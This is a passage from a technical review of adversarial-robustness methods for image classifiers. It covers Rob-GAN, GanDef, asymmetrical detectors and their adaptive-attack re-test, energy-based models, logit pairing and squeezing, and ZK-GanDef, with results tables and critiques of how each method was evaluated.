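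After this joint training, Liu and Hsieh fine-tune the network on classification alone, using attacked images of both kinds:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, \hat{x}+\delta, y)\Big]$$

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.74% with standard adversarial training to 57.43% with Rob-GAN. The limit was 0.04, but on pixels that run from −1 to 1, so it equals about 5/255 on the usual scale. Under a stronger attack, Liu and Hsieh report a rise from 29.6% to 36.4%. They also tested 143 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, where the gains were larger (limits converted to the usual scale):

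| Perturbation limit | Standard adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 20.05% | 32.4% |
| 1.3/255 | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| 2.6/255 | 12.52% | 19.1% |
| 3.8/255 | 8.32% | 13.7% |

Most of the gain on ImageNet seems to come from better classification in general. At the largest limit, Rob-GAN's classifier and the baseline each keep about 42% of their clean accuracy, but Rob-GAN's clean accuracy is higher.

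Attacking the discriminator during training also improved the generator. Liu and Hsieh compared Rob-GAN with SN-GAN, a leading conditional GAN of the time, using the Inception score. This score is higher when a separate classifier labels the generated images confidently and the images cover many classes. Rob-GAN overtook SN-GAN within 25 epochs on 64-pixel images and 50 epochs on 128-pixel images. Adding the attack made GAN training converge three to seven times faster.

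Their explanation starts from how much the generator must change to fool the discriminator. Suppose the discriminator's output changes by at most $L_D$ per unit of change in the image, and the image by at most $L_G$ per unit of change in the generator's weights $w$. To move the output from 0 (generated) to 1 (real), the generator needs an update $\Delta w$ with

$$1 \;\le\; L_D\, L_G\, \|\Delta w\|$$

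If the discriminator is fragile, $L_D$ is large, and the generator can fool it with a tiny update that produces something like an adversarial example rather than a better image. A robust discriminator forces the generator to make larger changes.

Rob-GAN needs more computation than standard adversarial training, since it adds a generator and runs PGD on the generated images too.

### GanDef: hiding the attack from a discriminator

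Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, gave the discriminator the classifier's logits $z$ instead of an image. It predicts $s$, which records whether the input was clean or perturbed. The classifier $C$ and discriminator $D$ play this game:

$$\min_C \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_C(z\mid x)\big] \;-\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_D(s\mid z)\big]$$

The first term is the classification loss, and the second is the discriminator's loss with a minus sign, so the classifier can lower the total by increasing the discriminator's loss. Setting γ to 0 removes the discriminator's influence and leaves ordinary adversarial training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images.

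Training alternates between the discriminator and the classifier. The discriminator trains on one or more batches of logits while the classifier's weights are fixed, and then the classifier gets one update while the discriminator is fixed. For CIFAR-10, 7-step PGD generates the perturbed images for these batches.

To argue that the game has a useful solution, Liu and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about whether an input is perturbed, and $H(S\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the logits are known. For any fixed classifier, the best possible discriminator outputs the true probabilities, and its average loss is then exactly $H(S\mid Z)$. The classifier's term cannot fall below $H(Z\mid X)$, the uncertainty about the logits given the image. With γ = 1, the value $J$ of the game therefore satisfies

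$$J \;\ge\; H(Z\mid X) - H(S\mid Z) \;\ge\; H(Z\mid X) - H(S)$$

The last step holds because knowing the logits cannot increase the average uncertainty about $s$. The game reaches the lower bound only if the classifier models the logits perfectly and the logits carry no information about $s$. If half the inputs are perturbed, $H(S)$ is log 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss of a discriminator that gives every input a probability of one half.

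Liu and colleagues conclude that a classifier at this optimum can defend against adversarial examples. Hiding $s$ would not be enough by itself. If an attack made the classifier label every cat a dog and every dog a cat, in equal numbers and with the logits exchanged to match, the overall distribution of logits would not change and the discriminator would have nothing to detect. The classification term has to rule this out, as it does in ordinary adversarial training. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and covers only the kinds of perturbation in the training data.

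In practice, the first version trained unsteadily, with clean accuracy on MNIST fluctuating from one epoch to the next. Liu and colleagues blamed the penalty for pushing the classifier to disguise the logits of every image. They changed the classifier's loss so that the penalty covers only perturbed images, whose logits and source labels are $\hat{z}$ and $\hat{s}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_C(z\mid x)\big] \;-\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_D(\hat{s}\mid \hat{z})\big]$$

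The discriminator still trains on logits from both kinds of image. Training became much steadier, and accuracy rose on clean and attacked images. Liu and colleagues say the proof still holds because they changed only the classifier's loss. But the two networks no longer train against each other on a single objective, so the bound above does not directly apply to the method they tested.

They used the same small convolutional classifier for every defence. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the accuracies were:

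| Training | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.69% | 18.43% | 6.48% | 6.44% |
| PGD images only | 82.06% | 56.18% | 51.51% | 48.33% |
| Clean and PGD images | 83.70% | 52.21% | 47.11% | 43.48% |
| Logit pairing | 84.21% | 51.63% | 46.53% | 43.28% |
| GanDef | 84.05% | 54.14% | 49.21% | 45.62% |
| GanDef-Comb | 63.97% | 87.61% | 80.39% | 73.56% |

Training on clean and PGD images uses the same data as GanDef but no discriminator, so comparing the two shows the discriminator's contribution most clearly. GanDef is 2.1 points better under 20-step PGD and 0.4 points better on clean images. Training on PGD images alone is 2.7 points more robust than GanDef but 2.0 points less accurate on clean images. Logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of a clean image and its perturbed copy. Its training diverged on CIFAR-10 until Liu and colleagues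 cut the penalty's weight to 0.01, so its row is weak evidence of how the method performs at full strength. On MNIST, the defences differed by less than two points under 80-step PGD, and GanDef had the lowest accuracy of the four without a detector, at 93.62%.

GanDef therefore offers a slightly different balance between clean and robust accuracy but does not reduce computation. Liu and colleagues also built a version that trains on random noise instead of PGD examples.

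### Keeping the discriminator as a detector

GanDef-Comb, the last row of the table, still uses the discriminator after training. It flags any input that the discriminator rates as more likely perturbed than clean. Flagging an attack counts as a success for the defence, even if the classifier would have mislabelled the image, but flagging a clean image counts as an error.

The 73.56% under 20-step PGD therefore includes both correct classifications and rejections. The classifier alone gets 45.62% right, so the discriminator must reject about 51% of the attacked images that the classifier gets wrong. It also rejects about 24% of the clean images that the classifier gets right, which lowers clean accuracy from 84.05% to 63.97%. Against FGSM, a weaker attack, it rejects about 73% of the images that the classifier gets wrong.

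GanDef's training works against this second use, detection, because it rewards the classifier for removing the information that the discriminator needs to detect adversarial inputs. If the training succeeded completely, the discriminator would do no better than chance.

Whether GanDef-Comb beats training on PGD images alone depends on how many inputs are attacked. If that share is ρ, the two have equal overall accuracy when

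$$63.97(1-\rho) + 73.56\rho = 82.06(1-\rho) + 48.33\rho$$

$$\rho = \frac{18.09}{18.09 + 25.23} \approx 41.8\%$$

Liu and colleagues put the break-even value of ρ at 41.7%. They point out that ρ can also represent the relative importance of errors on attacked images. If attackers perturb only 1% of inputs, an error on an attacked image would have to count about 71 times as much as an error on a clean one for GanDef-Comb to come out ahead. Raising the discriminator's threshold would reject fewer clean images but also catch fewer attacks.

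A more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues report only attacks that targeted the classifier, and none that also tried to avoid detection. They therefore tested the discriminator only against what *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* calls a zero-knowledge adversary. An attacker who knew about the discriminator could add its output to the loss and follow the gradient through both networks, since the discriminator is also a neural network, with ten inputs. The 73.56% is thus an upper bound that a better attack could lower towards the classifier's own robust accuracy, which is at most 45.62%.

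### A detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, designed their detectors for an attacker who knows about them. They train a separate detector $h_k$ for each class $k$. It should output 1 for a genuine member of the class and 0 for anything else:

$$\min_{\theta_k} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(h_k(x+\delta),\, 0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\in k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x),\, 1\big)\Big]$$

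The training is "asymmetrical" because PGD perturbs only the images from outside the class. Detector $k$ receives only inputs that the classifier has already labelled $k$, so it must separate real members of that class from other images altered to pass as members. Strictly, training should use only perturbations that make the classifier output $k$. Dropping this condition gives the attacker more choice, so the new loss is an upper bound on the original, and PGD no longer needs the classifier. The defence therefore needs no gradients from the target model, but it still needs many from the detectors.

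The objective closely resembles a GAN's, with the detector as the discriminator and PGD in place of the generator. If perturbations were unlimited, PGD could turn outside images into perfect imitations of the class, and the detector would learn to give every image the same score. Limiting the perturbations prevents this, so the detector keeps some information about which images are typical of the class.

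Yin and colleagues used the detectors in two ways. Their *integrated classifier* takes a label from an ordinary classifier and rejects the input if that label's detector gives too low a score. Their *generative classifier* uses only the detectors, choosing the class with the highest detector score and rejecting the input if that score is too low.

They tested the CIFAR-10 detectors using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random clean image from its class above a random attacked image from another class. Under 40-step PGD at ε = 8/255, AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 across the ten detectors. Increasing the attack to 500 steps lowered AUC by less than 0.01 for the two detectors they checked.

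Robustness depended heavily on the step size in training. One detector, trained at ε = 2/255 with steps of 1/255, had an AUC of 0.9965 against 10 steps of 0.5/255 but only 0.8848 against 40 steps of 0.1/255. A detector trained with steps of 0.5/255 scored 0.9866 and 0.9892 against the same two attacks. Yin and colleagues suggest that large steps produce images that are easy to tell from natural ones, so the detector learns little from them.

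On MNIST, the generative classifier also kept some robustness to perturbations larger than the limit used in training. The standard adversarially trained classifier's error rose from 8% to 94.1% when ε increased from 0.3 to 0.4. Yin and colleagues found no such contrast on CIFAR-10.

Ten detectors take about ten times as much memory as one classifier of the same design, and they classified CIFAR-10 images about ten times more slowly. Yin and colleagues estimated that training was 2.7 times slower than ordinary adversarial training, excluding weight updates, and expected the slowdown to be greater with larger batches.

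### What a better attack did to the detectors

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the method because it seemed unusually sound. It had no obvious source of gradient masking, and its evaluation already included attacks on the complete system. They initially expected it to withstand their own attacks.

Its weakness was in the loss that Yin and colleagues had used to test it. For the integrated classifier, with logits $z_i$ and true class $y$, their attack maximised

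$$L(x', y) = \begin{cases}\max_{i\neq y} z_i(x') - z_y(x') & \text{if the classifier still outputs } y\\[4pt] \max_{i\neq y} h_i(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attack first fools the classifier and then raises the highest detector score among the wrong classes. But the system uses only the detector for the class the classifier outputs. If the classifier labels the image "dog" while the "cat" detector has the highest score, the attack uses its limited perturbation to raise the cat score, which does not help prevent rejection. The attack on the generative classifier has a similar fault, because it can increase its loss by raising all ten scores equally, which leaves the predicted class unchanged.

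Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class $t$ at the start:

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} z_t(x') - \max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') & \text{if this margin is below } \kappa\\[4pt] h_t(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The small constant κ makes sure that the classifier clearly favours $t$ before the attack turns to the matching detector. For the generative classifier, detector scores replace the logits in the margin. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 PGD steps towards each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With thresholds that reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 changed as follows:

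| System | Original attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Generative classifier | 55% | 37% |

After this, even the generative classifier was less robust than a network with standard adversarial training, although it required training ten detectors. Its 37% accuracy was still far above an undefended network's. Doubling the attack steps to 200 and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, and Tramèr and colleagues thought it was unlikely to fall much further.

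Tramèr and colleagues also suggested that the training objective was a cause. Each detector is trained to give low scores to attacked images from other classes, but not to give high scores to attacked images from its own. An attacker can therefore lower the true class's score while raising another's. Training all ten detectors on every attacked image might fix this, but they did not test it.

The re-test also matters for GanDef-Comb, whose detector has not even been attacked directly. Yin and colleagues did attack their detectors directly, but still overestimated the integrated system's robust accuracy by 19 points because they chose a poor loss.

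### Classifiers that also generate images, 2019–2026

The detectors' scores also define a generative model. Yin and colleagues treated $-h_k(x)$ as an *energy*, a number that is low for likely images and high for unlikely ones. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that an ordinary classifier's logits $f_\theta(x)[y]$ can serve the same purpose:

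$$p_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\exp(f_\theta(x)[y])}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad E_\theta(x) = -\log \sum_y \exp(f_\theta(x)[y])$$

$Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, but nobody can compute it for a realistic network. A joint energy-based model (JEM) learns both to classify images and to give real images lower energy than those it generates. It generates images by following the energy's gradient downhill with added noise. This sampling often makes training unstable.

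JEM improved robustness over ordinary training, but not enough to replace adversarial training. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured JEM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 4.28%. A later variant, SADA-JEM, had 43.64% accuracy under PGD but only 29.63% under AutoAttack.

*A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the energy framework to explain how adversarially trained models can also generate images. PGD examples act like the generated images in JEM's training, in that the model learns to raise their energy relative to that of real data. *Learning Energy-Based Models with Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022) developed the asymmetrical method into an image generator and showed that its energy function learns which images are possible,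 but not how likely each one is.

*Dual Adversarial Training* (DAT), first released in October 2025 under the title *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, brings these ideas together in one network. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, add two losses. One is the standard adversarial training loss. The other trains the energy to separate real images $x$ from artificial ones $\tilde{x}$, with σ as the logistic function:

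$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-E_\theta(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-\sigma(-E_\theta(\tilde{x})))\big]$$

PGD makes $\tilde{x}$ by starting from an unrelated image and moving it towards lower energy for T steps. The same procedure generates images after training. Because σ flattens at extreme energies, the loss produces smaller updates there, which helps keep training stable.

Yin and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR and 3.0 on ImageNet. An ℓ2 limit caps the perturbation's overall length instead of its largest pixel change, so the results are not comparable with those at 8/255. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better.

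| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ2) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10, DAT (T = 40) | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 72.16% | 47.78% | 23.59 |
| CIFAR-100, DAT (T = 45) | 65.76% | 45.94% | 10.73 |
| ImageNet, standard adversarial training | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
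| ImageNet, DAT (T = 15) | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |

The ImageNet rows use ResNet-50, a common mid-sized classifier. DAT generates much better images than standard adversarial training, but robust accuracy stays the same or falls slightly, and clean accuracy falls in every case. More PGD steps improve the images but lower both accuracies. With a larger network, ConvNeXt-Large, DAT reached 56.40% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 33.38% for the baseline. But the baseline was trained for an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, so much of the difference may come from training DAT for the ℓ2 limit used in the test.

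DAT can start from a network that has already been adversarially trained. Yin and colleagues put DAT's total computation at 1.05 to 1.56 times that of standard adversarial training. The extra computation brings little benefit to a developer who wants only a robust classifier.

Jiang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind L2L, claim a large gain in robustness as well. Their method, EB-JDAT, models clean images, adversarial examples and labels together. It searches for perturbations that raise an image's energy, then trains the network to close the gap:

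$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \big(E_\theta(\tilde{x}\mid x) - E_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

The training objective adds this term to the robust classification loss and JEM's loss on generated images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the better of two versions reached 90.39% clean accuracy and 66.30% accuracy under AutoAttack after about 67 hours of training on one consumer graphics card. Adversarial training with a million diffusion-generated images reached 91.12% and 63.35% with the same type of classifier. Jiang and colleagues timed single batches and extrapolated to estimate that this adversarial training would take about 1,438 hours on the same card.

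If these figures hold, EB-JDAT is slightly more robust for about a twentieth of the computation. However, in the paper's ablation, one version without either energy term, which the paper describes as standard adversarial training, still scored 62.96% under AutoAttack before training collapsed, compared with 64.61% for the complete method. The other adversarial training methods in the comparison scored between 50% and 56% with the same type of classifier. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from something other than the energy terms, which the ablation does not identify.

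AutoAttack lowered that version's accuracy by only 0.1 points more than 20-step PGD did, while the difference was about two to eight points for eight of the nine rival methods. This could mean that PGD had already found nearly all the adversarial examples, or that both PGD and the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack missed many of them. Jiang and colleagues used AutoAttack without adapting it to their defence. An adaptive attack on the energy and the logits together would better test the 66.30% figure.

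## 2018–2019: Random noise in place of adversarial examples

In 2018 and 2019, several groups trained classifiers on images with random noise in place of adversarial examples, and added a term to the loss to gain more robustness from the noise. Liu and colleagues call this approach zero-knowledge training. Adding noise to an image takes almost no computation and, unlike all the methods described so far, requires no gradients with respect to an input during training.

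### Pairing and squeezing logits

The approach began as a control experiment. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried to make adversarial training with PGD work on ImageNet. The training took about six days on 53 machines, each with its own graphics card. To make the trained models more robust, they introduced logit pairing between each clean image and its adversarial copy.

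They wanted to know how much of the benefit came from the penalty itself and how much from matching each image with its own copy. In the control, they therefore paired random clean images, which usually belonged to different classes. The control turned out to be surprisingly robust, so they proposed it as a method of its own, clean logit pairing (CLP). For a batch of $m$ images with logits $f(x_i)$, the loss is

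$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \big\|f(x_i) - f(x_{i+m/2})\big\|_2^2$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

It is odd to ask a classifier for similar logits on a cat and a truck. Kannan and colleagues guessed that CLP works by keeping all the logits small, which stops the network from becoming overconfident. Simple algebra supports the guess. If $z$ and $z'$ are the logits of two images drawn independently, then

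$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z - z'\|_2^2 = 2\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_2^2 - \|\mathbb{E}\,z\|_2^2\big)$$

The right-hand side is twice the variance of the logits, so CLP penalises how much they vary from image to image. Kannan and colleagues tested the guess by penalising the size of the logits directly, a method called clean logit squeezing (CLS):

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big[L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\big\|f(x_i)\big\|_2\Big]$$

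Before applying either penalty, they added Gaussian noise to the training images, drawing a separate random number for each pixel value. The standard deviation σ sets the typical size of the noise. They compared the results with training on a mixture of clean and PGD images. The PGD perturbation limit was 0.3 with 40 attack steps on MNIST, and 12/255 with 10 steps on SVHN.

| Dataset and training | Clean | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
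|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean and PGD images | 98.8% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| MNIST, noise and CLS | 99.0% | 86.4% | 96.8% |
| SVHN, clean and PGD images | 96.9% | 44.4% | 55.4% |
| SVHN, noise and CLP | 95.5% | 39.1% | 55.8% |

Noise without a penalty gave about 25% accuracy on MNIST under white-box PGD, so most of the measured robustness appeared only when noise and the penalty were used together.

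CLP was attractive because it replaces the attack on every batch with a little arithmetic on the logits, of which there are only ten per image on these datasets. Kannan and colleagues point out that this added computation stays the same however large the network is.

Seven months later, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) showed that the white-box figures had overstated robustness. It used longer attacks with many restarts and found that CLP and CLS mostly make adversarial examples harder for PGD to find.

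### What the noise adds to the penalty

Small logits do not make a network robust by themselves. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, explain why with a linear approximation. Let $z_y$ be the logit of the true class and $z_j$ the logit of some other class. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε in the worst direction reduces the difference between them by ε times the sum of the absolute values of $\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j$. The smallest change that makes class $j$ win is therefore about

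$$\epsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}$$

Halving all the logits halves both the numerator and the denominator of $\epsilon_L$, so its value stays the same. A penalty on the logits therefore helps only if it shrinks the gradients more than it shrinks the gap between the logits. Shafahi and colleagues found that standard adversarial training reduces the gap but reduces the gradients much more.

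The formula works well for small perturbations. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, it predicted 55.0% accuracy, and the measured accuracy under a single-step attack was 56.2%. On MNIST, where ε is 0.3, it predicted 56.7% but the measured accuracy was 95.3%, so it is not useful for predicting accuracy under perturbations of that size.

Shafahi and colleagues tested squeezing and a related technique, label smoothing, which trains the network towards labels that give the wrong classes some probability too. Neither gave any robustness without noise. These are their MNIST accuracies under 40-step PGD:

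| Training | Clean | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing only | 99.36% | 0.00% |
| Squeezing only | 64.14% | 0.00% |
| Noise only (σ = 0.5) | 99.09% | 11.24% |
| Noise and label smoothing | 99.20% | 76.81% |
| Noise and squeezing | 99.21% | 79.13% |
| Standard adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% |

Label smoothing alone reduced the gradients, but it also collapsed the gap between the logits, and robustness fell slightly. With noise added, the gradients shrank dramatically. Shafahi and colleagues explain that a penalty only constrains the network at the points where it trains. Adversarial examples lie close to the training images but do not look like them, and noise makes the penalty apply in the surrounding region too. However, random noise does not favour the directions an attacker would choose.

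### ZK-GanDef: hiding noise from a discriminator

Liu and colleagues thought penalising the size of the logits was too crude because it ignores any pattern in them. Their method, ZK-GanDef, is GanDef with noisy images in place of PGD examples. Each batch contains equal numbers of original and noisy images. The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and pixel values range from −1 to 1. The classifier and discriminator take turns updating, as in GanDef, but the discriminator now uses the logits to predict whether an image is original or noisy. A larger weight γ on the discriminator's loss pushes the classifier more strongly towards logits that don't reveal the noise.

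The discriminator has hidden layers of 32, 64 and 32 units and about 4,600 weights, so it adds little computation. The noise is very strong. Its standard deviation of 1 is half the full range of a pixel, or about 128 on the 0–255 scale, and it pushes a mid-grey pixel outside the valid range about a third of the time. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is about 17 times the perturbation limit. Liu and colleagues took this setting from the work on CLP and CLS after contacting its authors, and they note that it may not be the best choice.

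The expected benefit depends on two inferences. The first is that if the logits contain no information about whether an image was noisy, the classifier must be using features that noise leaves intact. The second is that adversarial perturbations should leave those features intact too. GanDef's entropy argument supports only the first inference, because the discriminator's label now records whether an image was noisy, not whether it was attacked.

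Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy image is not necessarily an adversarial example. They rely on experiments by Kannan and colleagues that seemed to show that training on noise can produce a defence. By the time Liu and colleagues presented ZK-GanDef at a conference in June 2019, the attacks by Mosbach and colleagues had already undermined that evidence.

### Accuracy on three datasets

Liu and colleagues tested ZK-GanDef on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing. For each dataset they trained seven classifiers with the same network design. One had no defence, three used zero-knowledge training (CLP, CLS and ZK-GanDef), and three used full-knowledge training (on FGSM examples, on PGD examples, and with GanDef).

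All the attacks were white-box. Pixels ran from −1 to 1, so the perturbation limits of 0.6 on the two greyscale datasets and 0.06 on CIFAR-10 equal the usual 0.3 and roughly 8/255 on a 0-to-1 scale. PGD took 40 steps on the greyscale datasets and, according to the paper, 20 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
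|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.92% | 0.77% | 92.43% | 4.06% | 89.92% | 4.06% |
| CLP | 99.13% | 59.93% | 85.65% | 16.14% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| CLS | 99.24% | 60.63% | 86.37% | 14.17% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| ZK-GanDef | 98.95% | 98.71% | 81.95% | 63.34% | 79.33% | 54.85% |
| FGSM examples | 99.07% | 9.73% | 91.17% | 6.81% | 79.88% | 33.86% |
| Standard adversarial training | 99.15% | 95.60% | 82.33% | 71.80% | 82.06% | 51.51% |
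| GanDef with PGD examples | 99.10% | 95.31% | 84.09% | 59.51% | 84.05% | 49.21% |

Under PGD, ZK-GanDef did better than standard adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and worse on Fashion-MNIST. Both headline figures in the paper's abstract come from the Fashion-MNIST results under PGD, and both are differences in percentage points. The gain of "up to 49.17%" over other zero-knowledge methods is ZK-GanDef's 63.34 minus CLS's 14.17. The "maximum degradation of 8.46%" is standard adversarial training's 71.80 minus ZK-GanDef's 63.34. The 49.17 figure excludes CIFAR-10, where the gap under FGSM was larger, at 50.91 points, but only because CLP and CLS had failed to train.

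#### How much of the gain comes from the discriminator

The discriminator may not account for all of the 49-point gain. ZK-GanDef trains on both clean and noisy images, while CLP and CLS train only on noisy ones. Liu and colleagues also tuned ZK-GanDef for these experiments but took the settings for CLP and CLS from the earlier paper.

Those settings did not reproduce the earlier results. CLS reached 60.63% on MNIST, compared with the 86.4% that Kannan and colleagues reported for an attack with the same limit, step size and number of steps. The length of training may be one reason. Shafahi and colleagues raised a squeezed MNIST network's accuracy under PGD from 57.57% to 72.44% by training it four times as long.

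The experiment does not show whether the discriminator helps, because the seven classifiers do not include the most informative control. That control is ZK-GanDef with γ = 0, which keeps the clean and noisy images but removes the discriminator's influence.

#### The lead on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, ZK-GanDef's 3.3-point lead over standard adversarial training depends on the attack. BIM, which starts from the clean image instead of a random point, reduced ZK-GanDef's accuracy to 46.27% and standard adversarial training's to 49.21%. The lower of each method's accuracies under the two attacks is the tighter bound on its robustness, and by that measure ZK-GanDef is about three points behind.

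PGD is normally at least as strong as BIM, but here it was weaker against all four defences that trained successfully. The gap was two to three points for the three full-knowledge defences and 8.6 points for ZK-GanDef. If the starting point makes that much difference, a single run of PGD probably misses many adversarial examples. Random restarts would have given a better estimate of robustness.

The number of attack steps is also unclear. In the companion GanDef paper, Liu and colleagues report the same 51.51% for standard adversarial training under a 7-step attack, and 48.33% under 20 steps. If ZK-GanDef faced 20 steps, its lead under PGD should be about 6.5 points. If it faced only 7, its accuracy under 20 steps would probably be lower than 54.85%.

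#### Near-perfect accuracy on MNIST

On MNIST, PGD lowered ZK-GanDef's accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, and accuracy on FGSM examples (98.97%) was slightly higher than on clean images. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network learned to ignore shades of grey. This could give real protection, because the attack can move a black pixel from −1 to at most −0.4, which is still short of the midpoint. A network that in effect rounds each pixel to black or white would be almost unaffected.

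But rounding also flattens the input gradient, because a small change to a black pixel then has no effect on the output. PGD would fail on such a network even if another attack could succeed, for instance by changing the few grey pixels along the edges of a digit. An attack that uses no gradients would help to distinguish real robustness from gradient masking, but Liu and colleagues did not run one. They also tried DeepFool and CW, only on ZK-GanDef, and both attacks use gradients.

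Another reason for caution is that ZK-GanDef beat GanDef under PGD by 3.4 to 5.6 points on all three datasets, although GanDef was trained on PGD examples and ZK-GanDef was not. PGD may be worse at finding adversarial examples for a classifier trained on strong noise. Given the large difference between BIM and PGD on CIFAR-10, this seems much more likely to me than that training on strong noise protects better against PGD than training on PGD examples does.

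### Why CLP and CLS failed to train on CIFAR-10

With ten equally common classes, an accuracy of exactly 10.00% means that the network has learned nothing. Liu and colleagues looked into this by training CLS for 30 epochs with four combinations of noise and penalty:

| Noise (σ) | Penalty weight (λ) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | Loss stays flat |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | Loss stays flat |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Loss stays flat |
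| 0.1 | 0.01 | Loss falls |

CLP followed the same pattern, except that its loss became undefined in the first three cases. In the last case the networks trained but were no more robust than an undefended network. Liu and colleagues blame the simple penalty and the lack of clean images in the training data.

The formula for CLS suggests how the penalty could stop training altogether. Suppose that all the logits are zero. The penalty is then zero, and the classification loss is ln 10, or about 2.30, the same as for random guessing. Now let the logits grow to a small length $t$ in a direction $u(x)$, a vector of length 1 that depends on the image. To a first approximation, the average loss changes by

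$$-t\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_y - \bar{u}\big] + \lambda t$$

where $u_y$ is the entry for the true class and $\bar{u}$ is the average of all ten entries. Growing the logits only pays if $\mathbb{E}[u_y - \bar{u}]$ is greater than λ. For a perfect classifier this quantity is about 0.95, and for one that knows nothing it is 0. With λ = 0.4, the network therefore has to be well on its way to recognising the images before larger logits reduce the loss. Early in training it is not, so the penalty holds the logits at zero.

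This would explain the third case, where the noise was mild, but not the second, where λ was only 0.01. The likely cause in the second case is the noise, which was strong enough to hide most of the differences between CIFAR-10 images. ZK-GanDef used noise of the same strength, but half of its training images were clean.

Other groups succeeded in training networks with these penalties on CIFAR-10, using much weaker noise. Mosbach and colleagues used noise of 0.06, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ = 0.25. Clean accuracy was 73.9% with CLP and 81.7% with CLS, compared with 83.0% for an undefended network. Shafahi and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 20 to 30 on the 0–255 scale, about a fifth as strong as Liu and colleagues' noise. Their best squeezed network had 92.68% clean accuracy and 52.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD. They too found that training often failed if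 the squeezing penalty was large.

The failure on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the settings, not from a general limit of CLP and CLS. Under an attack of similar length, a well-tuned network trained with CLS scored about as well as ZK-GanDef, although a better attack might lower both scores.

### Training time

Liu and colleagues measured the time per epoch on a single GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card:

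| Training | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM examples | 7.83 s | 62.85 s |
| ZK-GanDef | 8.75 s | 71.20 s |
| Standard adversarial training | 110.85 s | 146.91 s |
| GanDef with PGD examples | 132.75 s | 257.72 s |

ZK-GanDef reduced the time per epoch by 92% on the greyscale datasets but only 52% on CIFAR-10. A full CIFAR-10 training run took 6.9 hours instead of 14.3.

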